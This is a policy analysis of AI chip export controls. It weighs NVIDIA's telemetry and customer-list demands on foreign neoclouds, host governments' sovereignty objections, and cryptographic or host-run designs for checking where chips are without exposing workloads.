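The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) is the more useful of the two for designing a better rule. The proposal offered an alternative: a provider with an approved program for deterring abuse might be exempt from the duty to identify its customers. The institute described the drawbacks of identifying customers and asked Commerce to make the alternative workable. With such an exemption, the government could learn that a provider polices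 its service and would not have to collect a file on every foreign customer.

The 2024 warning assumed that an unhappy customer could leave an American cloud for a foreign one. Rules attached to the chip weaken the threat of leaving, because a Malaysian neocloud probably runs on NVIDIA hardware too. The customer would have to find a cloud with different chips, or one willing to break the rules.

By autumn 2026, NVIDIA itself was reportedly asking foreign clouds about their customers. It told data center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Five people familiar with the matter said the limit covered only new contracts. NVIDIA's sales staff reportedly delivered the instruction verbally, and the company neither confirmed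 nor denied it. Later that month, some sellers reportedly went further and told neoclouds that they would supply no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which cites CNBC.

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that NVIDIA requires neoclouds to list their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. NVIDIA declined to comment and has not published the terms.

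An operator must sort its customers by nationality to show that it meets a 51% threshold. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access requires similar sorting. Faisal reports that overseas data centers now need a US license once they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. But an outside auditor could inspect the contracts and certify only that the Chinese share was below the limit, so the Jakarta bank's name would stay in the operator's files. NVIDIA reportedly demands more information than such a test would need.

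Operators have complained publicly about lost business and compliance work, and little about secrecy. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that foreign cloud providers scrambled to respond to the 51% rule and quotes the complaint "It will definitely hurt business." Rudometkin, the American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" that was time-consuming.

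The market's reaction is also poor evidence about privacy. Faisal reports that thousands of B300 chips bought for Chinese-rented data centers have come up for resale, and that the hourly rent for a B300 has fallen about 7% in a month, to $7.19. A ban on Chinese customers could have had the same effect without any reporting. The resales and lower rent are evidence of what losing Chinese business costs, but not of how much other customers would pay to keep their names private.

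### What fleet figures tell a supplier

Operators have a commercial reason to worry about who reads their data, because NVIDIA has interests in their market. Demand for its chips exceeds supply, so its allocations help decide which neoclouds grow. According to Faisal, it has also disclosed potential commitments of up to $32 billion to buy from neoclouds. An operator that sends NVIDIA its utilization figures therefore reveals the demand for its services to a company that may be backing a competitor.

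A supplier could use those figures to estimate an operator's revenue. Suppose a neocloud has 10,000 B300s, and telemetry shows them in use 60% of the time. At $7.19 per chip per hour, they would bring in about $31 million over 30 days. This estimate is rough, because some customers pay for chips that sit idle and others negotiate lower rates. But a supplier that could repeat it every month would know when an operator was struggling, and could bargain accordingly.

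NVIDIA already knows much about fleet size from its own sales, so it would learn relatively little from an inventory. Data on utilization and customers' future needs would be more valuable to it. BIS, by contrast, needs the inventory to look for missing chips, and it can do that without knowing how heavily the remaining ones are used. Limiting the export report to each chip's identity and location would therefore remove most of customers' fear of disclosure.

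The industry rarely mentions this fear in public. Trade associations that include NVIDIA have little reason to raise it, and operators waiting for their next chip allocation have good reason to keep quiet, so the silence is weak evidence that operators are content.

### The reporting channel as a way in

NVIDIA's best-known objection was about security. In August 2025, as some policymakers were proposing ways to disable chips remotely, it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. NVIDIA called built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and argued that they create single points of failure. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The main precedent it cited was the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in government access.

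That argument is strongest against remote disablement, the power to stop or slow a chip from afar. A chip that only reports information about itself gives an attacker less to exploit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also opposes the Chip Security Act, makes an argument that applies to reporting as well. An adversary who found a flaw in the location mechanism could learn where sensitive government, military and business systems are, and might use the flaw to disrupt them. Old chips could keep the flaw long after it was fixed in newer models. A site kept off the internet for safety would also have to open a connection to answer a ping.

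Supporters reply that the bill rules out the worst of this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause answers the charge that this bill mandates kill switches, but it does not bind later bills. According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. People who fear that reporting will lead to control can cite that plan.

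Fleet Intelligence, an existing NVIDIA product, illustrates the security risk. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, so in normal operation it has no command for stopping a chip. But NVIDIA instructs operators to install and upgrade it with full administrator rights. An attacker who inserted a malicious upgrade into the official channel could use those rights to do much more than read counters. Operators take the same risk with much other software, but they can usually choose whether to install it.

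The collected data would also be valuable to attackers. NVIDIA collects firmware versions partly to find machines with known security problems, and an attacker could use the same records to choose targets. A breach of the central service might therefore expose many operators at once. The risk would be lower if chips reported less data, or if each operator kept its own records until an auditor asked for them.

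### What is left after NVIDIA's reversal

In March 2026, the industry objected to more than the feasibility of the proposed mechanisms. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) also called them "new" and "untested", and warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips. It did not mention customers' privacy.

Foster's account and NVIDIA's later requirement undercut the claim of infeasibility. Foster recalled the reaction of NVIDIA's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). His account alone is modest evidence, because he wants the bill to pass and was describing private conversations from memory. But NVIDIA can hardly call such reporting infeasible while requiring it of its own customers.

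The word "untested" is easier to defend. NVIDIA has shown that it can collect reports from a large fleet, but not that the reports will expose a smuggler who is trying to defeat them. The association's complaint was also about "on-chip mechanisms", whereas Fleet Intelligence is software that runs on the server. Huizenga's version of the bill would accept audits and company statements too. A chipmaker could still oppose new tracking circuits without contradicting itself.

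NVIDIA can defend part of its August 2025 post in the same way. In it, the company objected to controls hardwired into the chip but made an exception for optional software that users control, installed with their "knowledge and consent". Neoclouds under the new requirement will know about the software and can read its code, but their consent is less free because they may lose their supply of chips if they refuse. NVIDIA can still object to kill switches after its reversal, but its assurance that monitoring would be optional no longer holds.

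Nobody has yet tested the warning about lost sales, so it still stands. ITI (2025), a letter from a technology trade group, predicted that Chinese chipmakers would market their products as "tracking-free". DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify location, but objects that a government mandate would make US control over American AI technology appear to be deepening. A more private chip design would reassure buyers who see it that way only if it also changed who imposed the requirement. NVIDIA's decision to impose the requirement itself might soften the impression, but the company presents the tool as a means of complying with US export law.

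Customers' own concerns also remain, because NVIDIA never had the right to withdraw them. If anything, its reversal makes them more pressing. NVIDIA argued for less disclosure when it opposed tracking, but it now plans to collect telemetry from every foreign neocloud and reportedly wants their customer lists as well.

Nearly all of this testimony comes from chipmakers, cloud companies, resellers and their lobbies, which have money at stake in the rules they describe. Some supporters of disclosure have commercial interests too. ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, citing NBC News, reports that six companies backing the Chip Security Act are in the business of tracking sensitive shipments. The views of customers like the bank in Jakarta appear here only as their suppliers describe them. The contracts these customers sign would be better evidence. They could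 show, for example, whether customers demand notice before an operator shares their names, or pay extra for machines that send no telemetry.

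## The case of host states against foreign observation

Cloud customers who fear exposure want less data to leave the machine, but a government may object even if almost none does, because part of its complaint is about who is entitled to ask for it. Several governments had to take a public position in November 2026, after the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. Their statements are better evidence than cloud companies' predictions about other people, since ministers were speaking for their own countries. But most were responding to a licensing rule, and few mentioned chips that report to a foreign exporter.

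### What governments could object to

One objection is that the reports give a foreign government intelligence on national computing capacity. A count of a country's advanced chips, with their models and how busy they are, gives a fair estimate of how much AI the country can train or run. In trade talks, an American negotiator who knew that a country's data centers were running at 95% of capacity could tell that it needed more chips soon, and could ask for more in return.

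A list of exact sites could also help an attacker, whether a hostile state that stole the list or the exporter itself in a later conflict. Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

Host states can also object that foreign observation undermines their authority. American export law follows the chip, so BIS can impose duties on an operator in Johor that Malaysia's parliament never voted on. BIS (2026) said in its announcement of the November rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and the announcement gives host governments no role. Private inspectors raise the same problem. *Nvidia impose la traçabilité de ses GPU IA aux néoclouds étrangers* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026)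 reports that NVIDIA's continuing visits to customers' sites are meant to confirm that equipment is still in an authorized area, so an American company will be checking compliance with American law on foreign soil.

Finally, the duty is not reciprocal. The United States does not let Malaysia observe data centers in Virginia, and it treats American companies abroad more leniently than their local competitors. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November license requirement excludes qualifying buyers with US headquarters, although the exporter must report those sales.

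Singapore has complained that evidence-sharing with the United States is one-sided. Its home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving Super Micro, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

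A design that reveals less could answer much of the worry about intelligence and targets. It would do little about authority or reciprocity, because a foreign government that can demand a yes or no is still giving orders to a local company. (The fear that someone could switch a chip off from afar is a separate matter, since it concerns control rather than observation.)

### China and the H20

China has objected to chip tracking more directly than any other government. It is an unusual host state because it is also the main target of the export controls.

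The H20 is a slower chip that NVIDIA designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The US government halted those sales in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA and alleged serious security problems in its chips. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors (hidden ways around normal security controls) in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

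Part of this was accurate. BusinessWorld's *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification* noted that the White House and members of both houses of Congress had proposed location verification, but nobody had made it a formal rule or written technical requirements. The proposals did not mean that a chip already on sale contained such a function, and the regulator's statement described no test of an H20.

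NVIDIA denied the charge at once. The following week, it published its *No Backdoors* post in English and Chinese, addressing both the regulator in Beijing and the lawmakers in Washington. It had a lot of money at stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company had said its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher if H20 sales had not stopped.

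The denial did not restore the market. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government and national security work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China. Officials had reportedly judged Chinese processors to be as good as the NVIDIA products that export rules allowed.

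There is a reasonable security case for what China did. Washington would learn little from an anti-smuggling check on an H20 sold legally in China, since it would already expect the chip to be there. But a more precise check might show which chips had reached a military laboratory. A cautious government would keep foreign chips out of such places even if no one had found a backdoor, and China's reported emphasis on government work fits that explanation.

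The wider guidance is harder to explain by security alone. The July summons was about the H20, while the September instruction covered a different chip and ordinary commercial buyers. The instruction also reportedly followed a comparison with Chinese products, as one would expect if the government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. The summons came just as H20 sales were about to resume, when an accusation would give Beijing the most leverage over NVIDIA. Most likely, security was a real motive for restricting government use, and improvements in domestic chips made a broader restriction practical. If so, a more private chip would probably not have changed the September decision.

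China's public complaints in late 2026 were about restrictions more than tracking. On November 12, the foreign ministry urged the United States not to use spying allegations involving NVIDIA to defend its technology limits, according to EconoTimes' *China Tells U.S. Not to Use Nvidia Spy Allegations* (2026). NVIDIA has since given China's regulator a better argument than it had in 2025, because the company pressed Washington to forgo location checks and now imposes them on foreign neoclouds. That doesn't vindicate the regulator's charge against the H20, because the regulator alleged something hidden in the chip, while Fleet Intelligence is published software that an administrator knowingly installs.

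### Southeast Asian governments under pressure

Southeast Asian governments were in a weaker position when the November rule arrived, because a minister who complained about American monitoring that month would have seemed to be protecting smugglers. A week before the rule, a scandal had broken over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the company denies wrongdoing. The United States later blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026).

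Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was willing to facilitate US checks on how companies there used the chips. He added that Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, though it would make sure that businesses complied with them, as AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) reports. These positions are consistent if American officials do the checking with Singapore's permission and help. Singapore and the United States also agreed to follow up on arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). On December 1, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised Singapore's cooperation and said Washington wanted it to shape the standard for trusted AI data centers. These statements support arranged checks but do not amount to consent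 to a continuous feed of telemetry.

Malaysia's position moved quickly:

- On November 12, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. Applicants would disclose who ran each facility, where it was and how many GPUs they were bringing in. He saw no law under which to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, if it had bought the chips for its own data centers (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).
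- On November 13, his ministry said that it was working with customs to find out whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia.
- By November 18, Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit. Johari said that data centers should comply with the US rules, and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew the requirements (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)).
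- By November 24, the government was preparing an advisory for operators about the blacklisted firms (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*).

Johari said that US authorities might want more extensive identity checks for customers from outside the United States. Such checks are closer to what the bank in Jakarta fears than anything a location check would reveal, and he raised them as something operators should expect. But he resisted acting on American suspicion alone, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." He said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that tenants had illegally re-exported chips, and he wanted to see names and shipping manifests.

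Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on chip manufacturing on December 1. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if the country wants to advance its semiconductor industry. His refusal shows that Malaysia will reject US demands when its freedom to trade with China is at stake. He was not asked to consider a reporting requirement for data centers, and he did not reject one.

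Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that the country was "prepared" for the rule and would scrutinize data centers more closely, Ang reports. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking its industry about its effects. Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary there as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. They found server racks with no GPUs in them, which gave the Americans their answer.

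These governments had strong reasons to cooperate. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026), and a data center without chips is worth little. By late November, NVIDIA had reportedly stopped server shipments to all four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply with the new rule (TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026)). Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said on November 27 that his government had not confirmed the halt. Cooperation under those conditions, like an operator's signature, shows that the chips were worth the terms, but it is poor evidence that the governments think the terms fair.

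It is also too early to treat their silence about Fleet Intelligence as acceptance. NVIDIA announced the requirement on November 30. Helberg's briefing and Anwar's remarks came the next day, and neither man is reported to have mentioned it.

The European Union and India are not among the five countries that now need licenses, although NVIDIA's requirement covers neoclouds in both. In January 2025, two EU commissioners publicly criticized an American rule, since withdrawn, that would have capped chip exports to some member states. They were concerned that Europeans might not get enough chips, so their criticism is little evidence of how the EU would respond to chips that arrive on time but report to Washington.

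### What a chip report would add

How much secrecy a government loses to a reporting chip depends on what outsiders can already see. Satellites photograph large data centers, and companies announce them to attract customers. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of major sites from building permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. Governments also publish figures, and India's government has advertised its subsidized pool of more than 38,000 GPUs as an achievement.

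| What a foreign government might want to know | What it can already use | What a chip could add |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centers are | Satellite images, permits, company announcements | Little for a commercial site, much for a hidden one |
| How much computing a site holds | Its power supply and cooling equipment | The number and model of the chips installed |
| Whether imported chips stayed in the country | Sales and customs records | Continuing evidence of where each chip is |
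| How busy the chips are | Rough power data, where available | Nothing from attestation or ping timing, but detailed figures from telemetry |
| Who uses them | Announcements, leaks, court cases | Usually nothing without the operator's rental records |

Chip reports would make foreign estimates of computing capacity more precise. If analysts know that a site has a 100-megawatt power supply, and assume that each chip needs between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, they can estimate that the site could hold between 50,000 and about 67,000 chips. But it might be half empty, or full of five-year-old hardware. An inventory report would replace that estimate with a count by model, and utilization figures would show how much of the capacity was in use. The intelligence objection is therefore fairly weak against a report of identity and rough location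 from a few commercial sites, but much stronger against telemetry from every neocloud in a country, which would provide detail that no satellite can.

A company in Malaysia or Singapore now has to apply for a license, so BIS will learn about the buyer before the chips leave. A report from the chips would mainly confirm that they stayed at the licensed location. Washington would learn more from the same report in Germany or India, where the new license requirement doesn't apply.

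Trade records are a poor guide to where chips end up. Prime Minister Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go on to other countries, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026). Someone who relied on sales figures would greatly overestimate how much computing Singapore has, and might suspect it of smuggling. Singapore could benefit from location reports showing that the chips are elsewhere. Objections based on sovereignty tend to obscure the fact that a host state may have its own reasons to want better evidence.

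The fear that reporting would make a site a target looks weak for big commercial sites. An attacker doesn't need a chip report to find a building the size of several football fields with its own electrical substation. The strikes in the Gulf are evidence that such buildings are vulnerable, but not that disclosure made them so. A ministry with a few hundred chips in an unmarked building has much more to lose from disclosure. NVIDIA's requirement seems not to apply to such a ministry, but the Chip Security Act could. A central list would also save an attacker from having to compile one from photographs and permits, and it could distinguish AI clusters from ordinary server halls.

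Host states can object that chip reporting subjects companies on their territory to foreign authority. A company must install software or answer a query because a foreign law, or a supplier enforcing one, requires it. A satellite takes pictures without anyone's help, so comparisons with satellites do not answer this objection. A government could reasonably tolerate the satellite and resent the query, even if the query revealed less.

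The governments that cooperated in November kept control of enforcement in their own countries. Singapore offered to facilitate checks rather than have American officials run them, and Indonesian officials carried out the raid that the FBI wanted. Malaysia's proposed law would collect each facility's operator, location and GPU numbers, which is much of what BIS would want in an inventory. The EU already requires larger data centers to report their energy use to a European database, though it publishes only totals. The case for such governments is that they should keep these records themselves, since they can hardly argue that nobody should.

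A host-run register would weaken that objection, but the exporter would have to trust the host. Washington has some reason to hesitate. Tan notes a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips in Johor for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. When Johari first responded to the allegations against Speedmatrix, he said he could see no law under which to investigate the company. Signed reports from the chips could help, because Malaysia could hold the register while BIS checked a sample of its entries against the reports.

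The complaint that the duty is one-sided might be the easiest to address. The United States is unlikely to open its own data centers to Malaysian inspectors, but it could send each host government the same inventory it receives from operators in that country. Malaysia's customs officers spent part of November trying to find out whether chips had left the country, and that inventory would have given them a list of serial numbers to start from.

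## The case for proofs that hide workloads and sites

Suppose an export license requires chips to stay in Malaysia and run approved firmware. Checking compliance takes only two facts about each chip, but Fleet Intelligence collects dozens, including power draw and hostnames. On one view, much of the conflict over chips that report to an exporter comes from collecting more data than is needed to check compliance. Privacy-preserving attestation would send the verifier only a pass or fail result.

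Supporters of tracking already make a modest version of this argument. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that timing a chip's reply can confirm its location "without sending any additional data". The CAIS Action Fund points out that operators already record power patterns that could reveal training schedules, and it considers it reasonable by comparison to check that a chip is within 50 miles of its site. Avellar and Grunewald rate ping timing "not invasive" and on-site inspections "invasive". These are analysts' judgments, and operators or ministries might rate the methods differently. The comparison with telemetry is also weaker when one tool collects both telemetry and location data, as Fleet Intelligence does.

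### Whose consent the designs need

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a private check for a much harder rule, a ban on training certain AI models. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and give the inspector only hashes of it. The inspector would later pick chips at random, and both sides would rerun short stretches of the training on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both trust, with no outside connection. The inspector would learn whether the transcript was genuine and whether the training broke a rule, without seeing the data or the model.

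Inspections have to be more intrusive to catch smaller violations. Shavit calculated that an inspector checking an owner with 100,000 chips would need about 24,300 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a run about 400 times as large, 60 inspections a year would be enough.

Shavit calls the scheme "fundamentally non-coercive" because it needs the continuing consent of the company or government under inspection. But inspectors would treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would. With rented chips, it is also unclear whose consent would count, because the transcript would belong to the cloud customer and the operator could not hand it over alone.

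Two 2024 reports, one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND and one by Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, focused on mechanisms in the chip itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites both on the difficulty of making chips tamper-proof, and the RAND report on the risk that an adversary could abuse a chip that needs a license to run. The 2025 paper suggests giving the inspector "visibility but not veto power" by having the owner's machines issue the licenses while the inspector only watches.

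*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. These processors could combine detailed reports from many chips into one statement, for example that a training run stayed below a limit. The design would be open source, and the power to set rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A host state's consent may depend more on who sets the rules than on the cryptography, since the same hardware could enforce the operator's own rules or Washington's.

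Baker and colleagues list several ways to get host states to take part, including dialogue, sanctions, and using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, proposes an incentive instead. BIS would allow exports of additional chips if they had a "High Security" certification, which could include privacy-preserving location checks.

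In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call the conflict between proving compliance and staying secure the central political challenge for some agreements. They judge that states cannot verify rules on data center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They consider deals to share AI chips verifiable today if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse, and they expect the same condition to apply in five years. Better proofs might therefore make a host readier to accept reporting without making the exporter much readier to sell.

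These are mostly arguments about what ought to be acceptable. Baker and colleagues checked their findings in 18 interviews with specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. These specialists can judge whether a design would leak information, but not whether the bank in Jakarta would sign a contract that included it.

The one observed case is a small demonstration that OpenMined, a nonprofit, ran with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The parties inspected shared code and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that others could use the approach at scale today. The demonstration shows that a company and a government body will exchange results this way when both want the answer. But all three organizations volunteered, and none was enforcing an export law on another's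 territory.

### Three weekly reports from one site

Suppose the neocloud near Johor Bahru has 10,000 B200s. Its license requires it to keep the chips within 40 km of the city, run approved firmware on them, and report every week.

A rule that all 10,000 chips must pass would not work, because some chips break down in ordinary use. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the neocloud would replace 45 chips a year, and at least one would need replacing in about 58% of weeks. Suppose the rule allows up to 50 failures. This week 9,990 chips pass and ten fail. Three of the ten have an outdated driver, six are out for repair, and an employee has sold one.

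If the operator sends full records, BIS gets each chip's serial number, firmware, rough location and telemetry. One telemetry reading per chip per minute adds up to about 100 million readings a week. BIS can see that three chips have old drivers and seven aren't reporting. It can't tell whether those seven were stolen or are being repaired, but it knows which serial numbers to ask about.

With a **host-run verifier**, the operator sends the same records to a Malaysian agency, which checks them and sends BIS a signed "pass". BIS receives one bit of information a week, and the sold chip goes unnoticed because it falls within the allowance.

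**A cryptographic proof.** This design uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It might work like this:

1. BIS and the operator agree on a list of the 10,000 chips, the boundary of the permitted zone and the approved firmware.
2. Each week, BIS issues a fresh random number. Every working chip signs a report containing it, and landmark servers time the replies and sign the results.
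3. The operator collects the signed reports and keeps them.
4. The operator's software computes a proof that it holds valid reports from at least 9,950 different chips on the list, all with approved firmware and with timings that fit the zone.
5. BIS checks the proof. It learns that the site passed, but not which chips failed or where in the zone the others are.

| Party | Full records | Host-run verifier | Cryptographic proof |
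|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter state | Learns every chip's identity, firmware, rough location and activity; must trust the chipmaker's keys | Learns pass or fail; must trust the host government and the chipmaker's keys | Learns pass or fail; must trust the chipmaker's keys, the landmark servers and the proof software |
| Host state | Learns nothing unless the exporter shares; must trust the exporter to guard the records | Learns everything in the records; must trust the chipmaker's keys and firmware list | Learns pass or fail if it also checks the proof; must trust the proof software |
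| Operator | Learns nothing new; must trust the exporter with its fleet figures | Learns the verdict; must trust its own government with its fleet figures | Learns the verdict; must trust the proof software |
| Cloud customer | Learns nothing; must trust the operator and the exporter | Learns nothing; must trust the operator and the host government | Learns nothing; must trust the operator |
| Chipmaker | Learns whatever passes through its own service; must trust the exporter not to drive buyers away | May learn which chips the host is checking, from requests to its revocation server | May learn the same from the operator's requests |

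In all three designs, everyone outside the chipmaker must also trust the chips to send nothing beyond the agreed report. The designs differ more in how they deal with the other objections:

| Objection | Full records | Host-run verifier | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry exposes customers' work | Remains | Applies to the host government instead | Answered |
| Fleet figures reach a supplier or foreign state | Remains | Mostly answered | Answered |
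| The exporter can map national computing capacity | Remains | Mostly answered | Mostly answered |
| A foreign government gives orders to local companies | Remains | Softened, since a local agency does the checking | Remains |
| The duty is one-sided | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The chip may contain hidden functions | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The exporter must take the host's word | Does not arise | New problem | Does not arise |
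| The exporter loses leads | Does not arise | New problem | New problem |

The cryptographic proof helps the cloud customer most, and the host-run verifier helps the host state most. A design that satisfies one can lead the other to object. A bank in Jakarta, for example, might prefer that BIS receive its operator's telemetry rather than a Malaysian agency with ties to local competitors.

Much of the privacy gain would come from leaving out telemetry, and doing that needs no cryptography. The operator could send BIS a plain list of serial numbers, each marked as passing or failing. Compared with that list, the proof would hide only which chips were failing, and BIS already knows from the license application how many chips the site should have. The proof would add more privacy in countries outside the new license rule.

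Even if a chip's report hides workloads and sites, any government with power over the data center's operator could still seek the operator's own records. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and estimates that US companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value. The US government could seek records on those projects from the companies that operate them.

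### Sharing control of the verifier

With a hybrid, the exporter might not have to rely on the host's word. The Malaysian agency would collect the records but forward a cryptographic proof instead of a verdict, so it could not invent reports from missing chips. It could still falsify the chips' location if it ran the landmark servers.

BIS could avoid this by putting a landmark in Singapore, just across the strait. But a 40 km circle around Johor Bahru also includes Singapore, so the timing could show that the chips had not gone to Shenzhen without showing which side of the border they were on. That would probably satisfy an exporter worried about China, but it would not help Malaysian customs.

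The two governments could also run the verifier together. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster in which the inspecting side supplies the computers and secures them against tampering, while the inspected side controls the building and monitors everything that leaves it. In Johor, BIS would provide the machines, and Malaysian officials would let only a pass or fail result out of the room. Arms inspectors have used a similar device, called an information barrier, to measure secret objects. Harack and colleagues propose a larger version, a data center that both sides verify.

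Under joint control, each side would rely less on the other's honesty, but Malaysia would have to accept American equipment on its soil or send sealed records to a neutral country. A government that objects mainly to a foreign presence could find this worse than a weekly list of serial numbers.

### Flaws in the chip

A flaw in the chip could let an operator forge its reports, or let someone else extract more than the agreed answer. Baker and colleagues give several reasons to expect flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the technologies it and AMD use for confidential computing and for anchoring a chip's signatures. On NVIDIA's AI chips, the processor that handles security also does other work, which makes it harder to secure. Owners usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120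 billion.

Physical checks could catch some forgery, and Shavit's scheme relies on them because most attacks on hardware leave damage that an inspector can find. The owner could send sampled chips to a neutral site instead of admitting inspectors to the data center. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS name chips by serial number and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A few such requests would be a modest burden for a site that already replaces 45 chips a year.

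None of this helps a host that distrusts the chipmaker. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of methods for checking a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Publishing the design would help only if buyers could confirm that their chips matched it. Code reviews like those Huawei has offered foreign governments have the same problem.

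How much this matters depends on the secret being protected. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers were not trying to keep out the United States or China. On that view, the bank in Jakarta could reasonably rely on existing chips, but a defense ministry should not.

### Proving that nothing else leaves

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid trusting the chip at all. Their gateway would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world, hash everything that passed, and send only the hashes to the verifier. A passive optical splitter on the verifier's line would give the operator a copy of every bit sent, so the operator could confirm that each hash was correct and that nothing else was sent.

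A determined designer could still hide a message in innocent-looking data. For example, the gateway could send a hash slightly early to signal 1 and slightly late to signal 0, or encode a secret in numbers that are supposed to be random. The design therefore re-times the messages and has both sides contribute to the random numbers so that neither can rig them. It also assumes that someone guards the site, since a splitter on a cable does not detect a hidden radio.

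The gateway's main purpose is to let a verifier confirm that a data center ran no undeclared work. For that, the operator would have to store the traffic behind the hashes for as long as the agreement required. This is a drawback for customers, because the bank's queries could stay in an archive for years, available for a later check, when the operator might otherwise have deleted them. An export check doesn't require storing customers' traffic, because the host could put the splitter only on the line that carries the weekly report and block the chips from contacting the verifier in any other way.

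### What the reply itself gives away

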